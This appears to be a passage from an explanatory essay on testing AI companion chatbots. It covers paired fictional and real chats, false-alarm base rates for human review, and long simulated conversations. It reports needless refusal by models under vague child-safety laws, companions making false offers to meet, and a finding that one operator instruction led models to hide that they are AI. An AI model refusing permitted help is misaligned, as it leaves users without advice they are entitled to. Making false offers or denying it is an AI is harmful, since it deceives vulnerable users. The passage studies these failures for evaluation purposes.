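A model that refused everything would do very well on most of these tests and fail only the last. Needless refusal is likely to become more common as the laws get broader. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warns that several of New York's categories are vague and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a company may decide that its companion shouldn't discuss a child's friends at all, which would leave the child with the gaming friend without advice.

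Developers can measure both kinds of error with paired chats that differ in one detail. For example, Harold and June catch a train in their story in one chat, and Harold asks for the real timetable in the other. Suppose a model breaks character in 96% of the real cases and 10% of the fictional ones. If 100 of every 100,000 chats about trains involve real plans, the model will interrupt 96 users correctly and 9,990 needlessly.

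That may be acceptable when the interruption is one dull sentence. It would be a terrible basis for alerting human reviewers, who would receive about 10,000 chats to find 96 people, so the reviewer in Harold's case hears about him only after Harold writes that he is leaving anyway.

The acceptable rate therefore depends on the type of failure. Ordinary software protects Priya's number, so a single leak in testing means the software has a fault and the release should wait. False offers to meet come from the model, and no test can show that they never happen. Even 3,000 varied chats without a false offer could not rule out a low rate, and running the same 30 scripts 100 times each would prove much less.

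The tests also have to resemble the product. They should use the operator's actual instructions, because REALITYTEST found that one line telling a model to hide that it is an AI sharply reduced how often it admitted being one. Some chats should run to thousands of messages, as Small's did. Simulated users are cheap enough for chats this long, but they may write more clearly than a man recovering from a stroke, so the developer should base some of them on real transcripts, with permission from the writers or their families.

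Adult volunteers need to read June's correction and then explain who would be at the restaurant, because a simulation can't show whether Harold would understand it. From 2028, California will require operators that admit children to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. In those tests, operators could also have children read a companion's invitation and explain who would be there.
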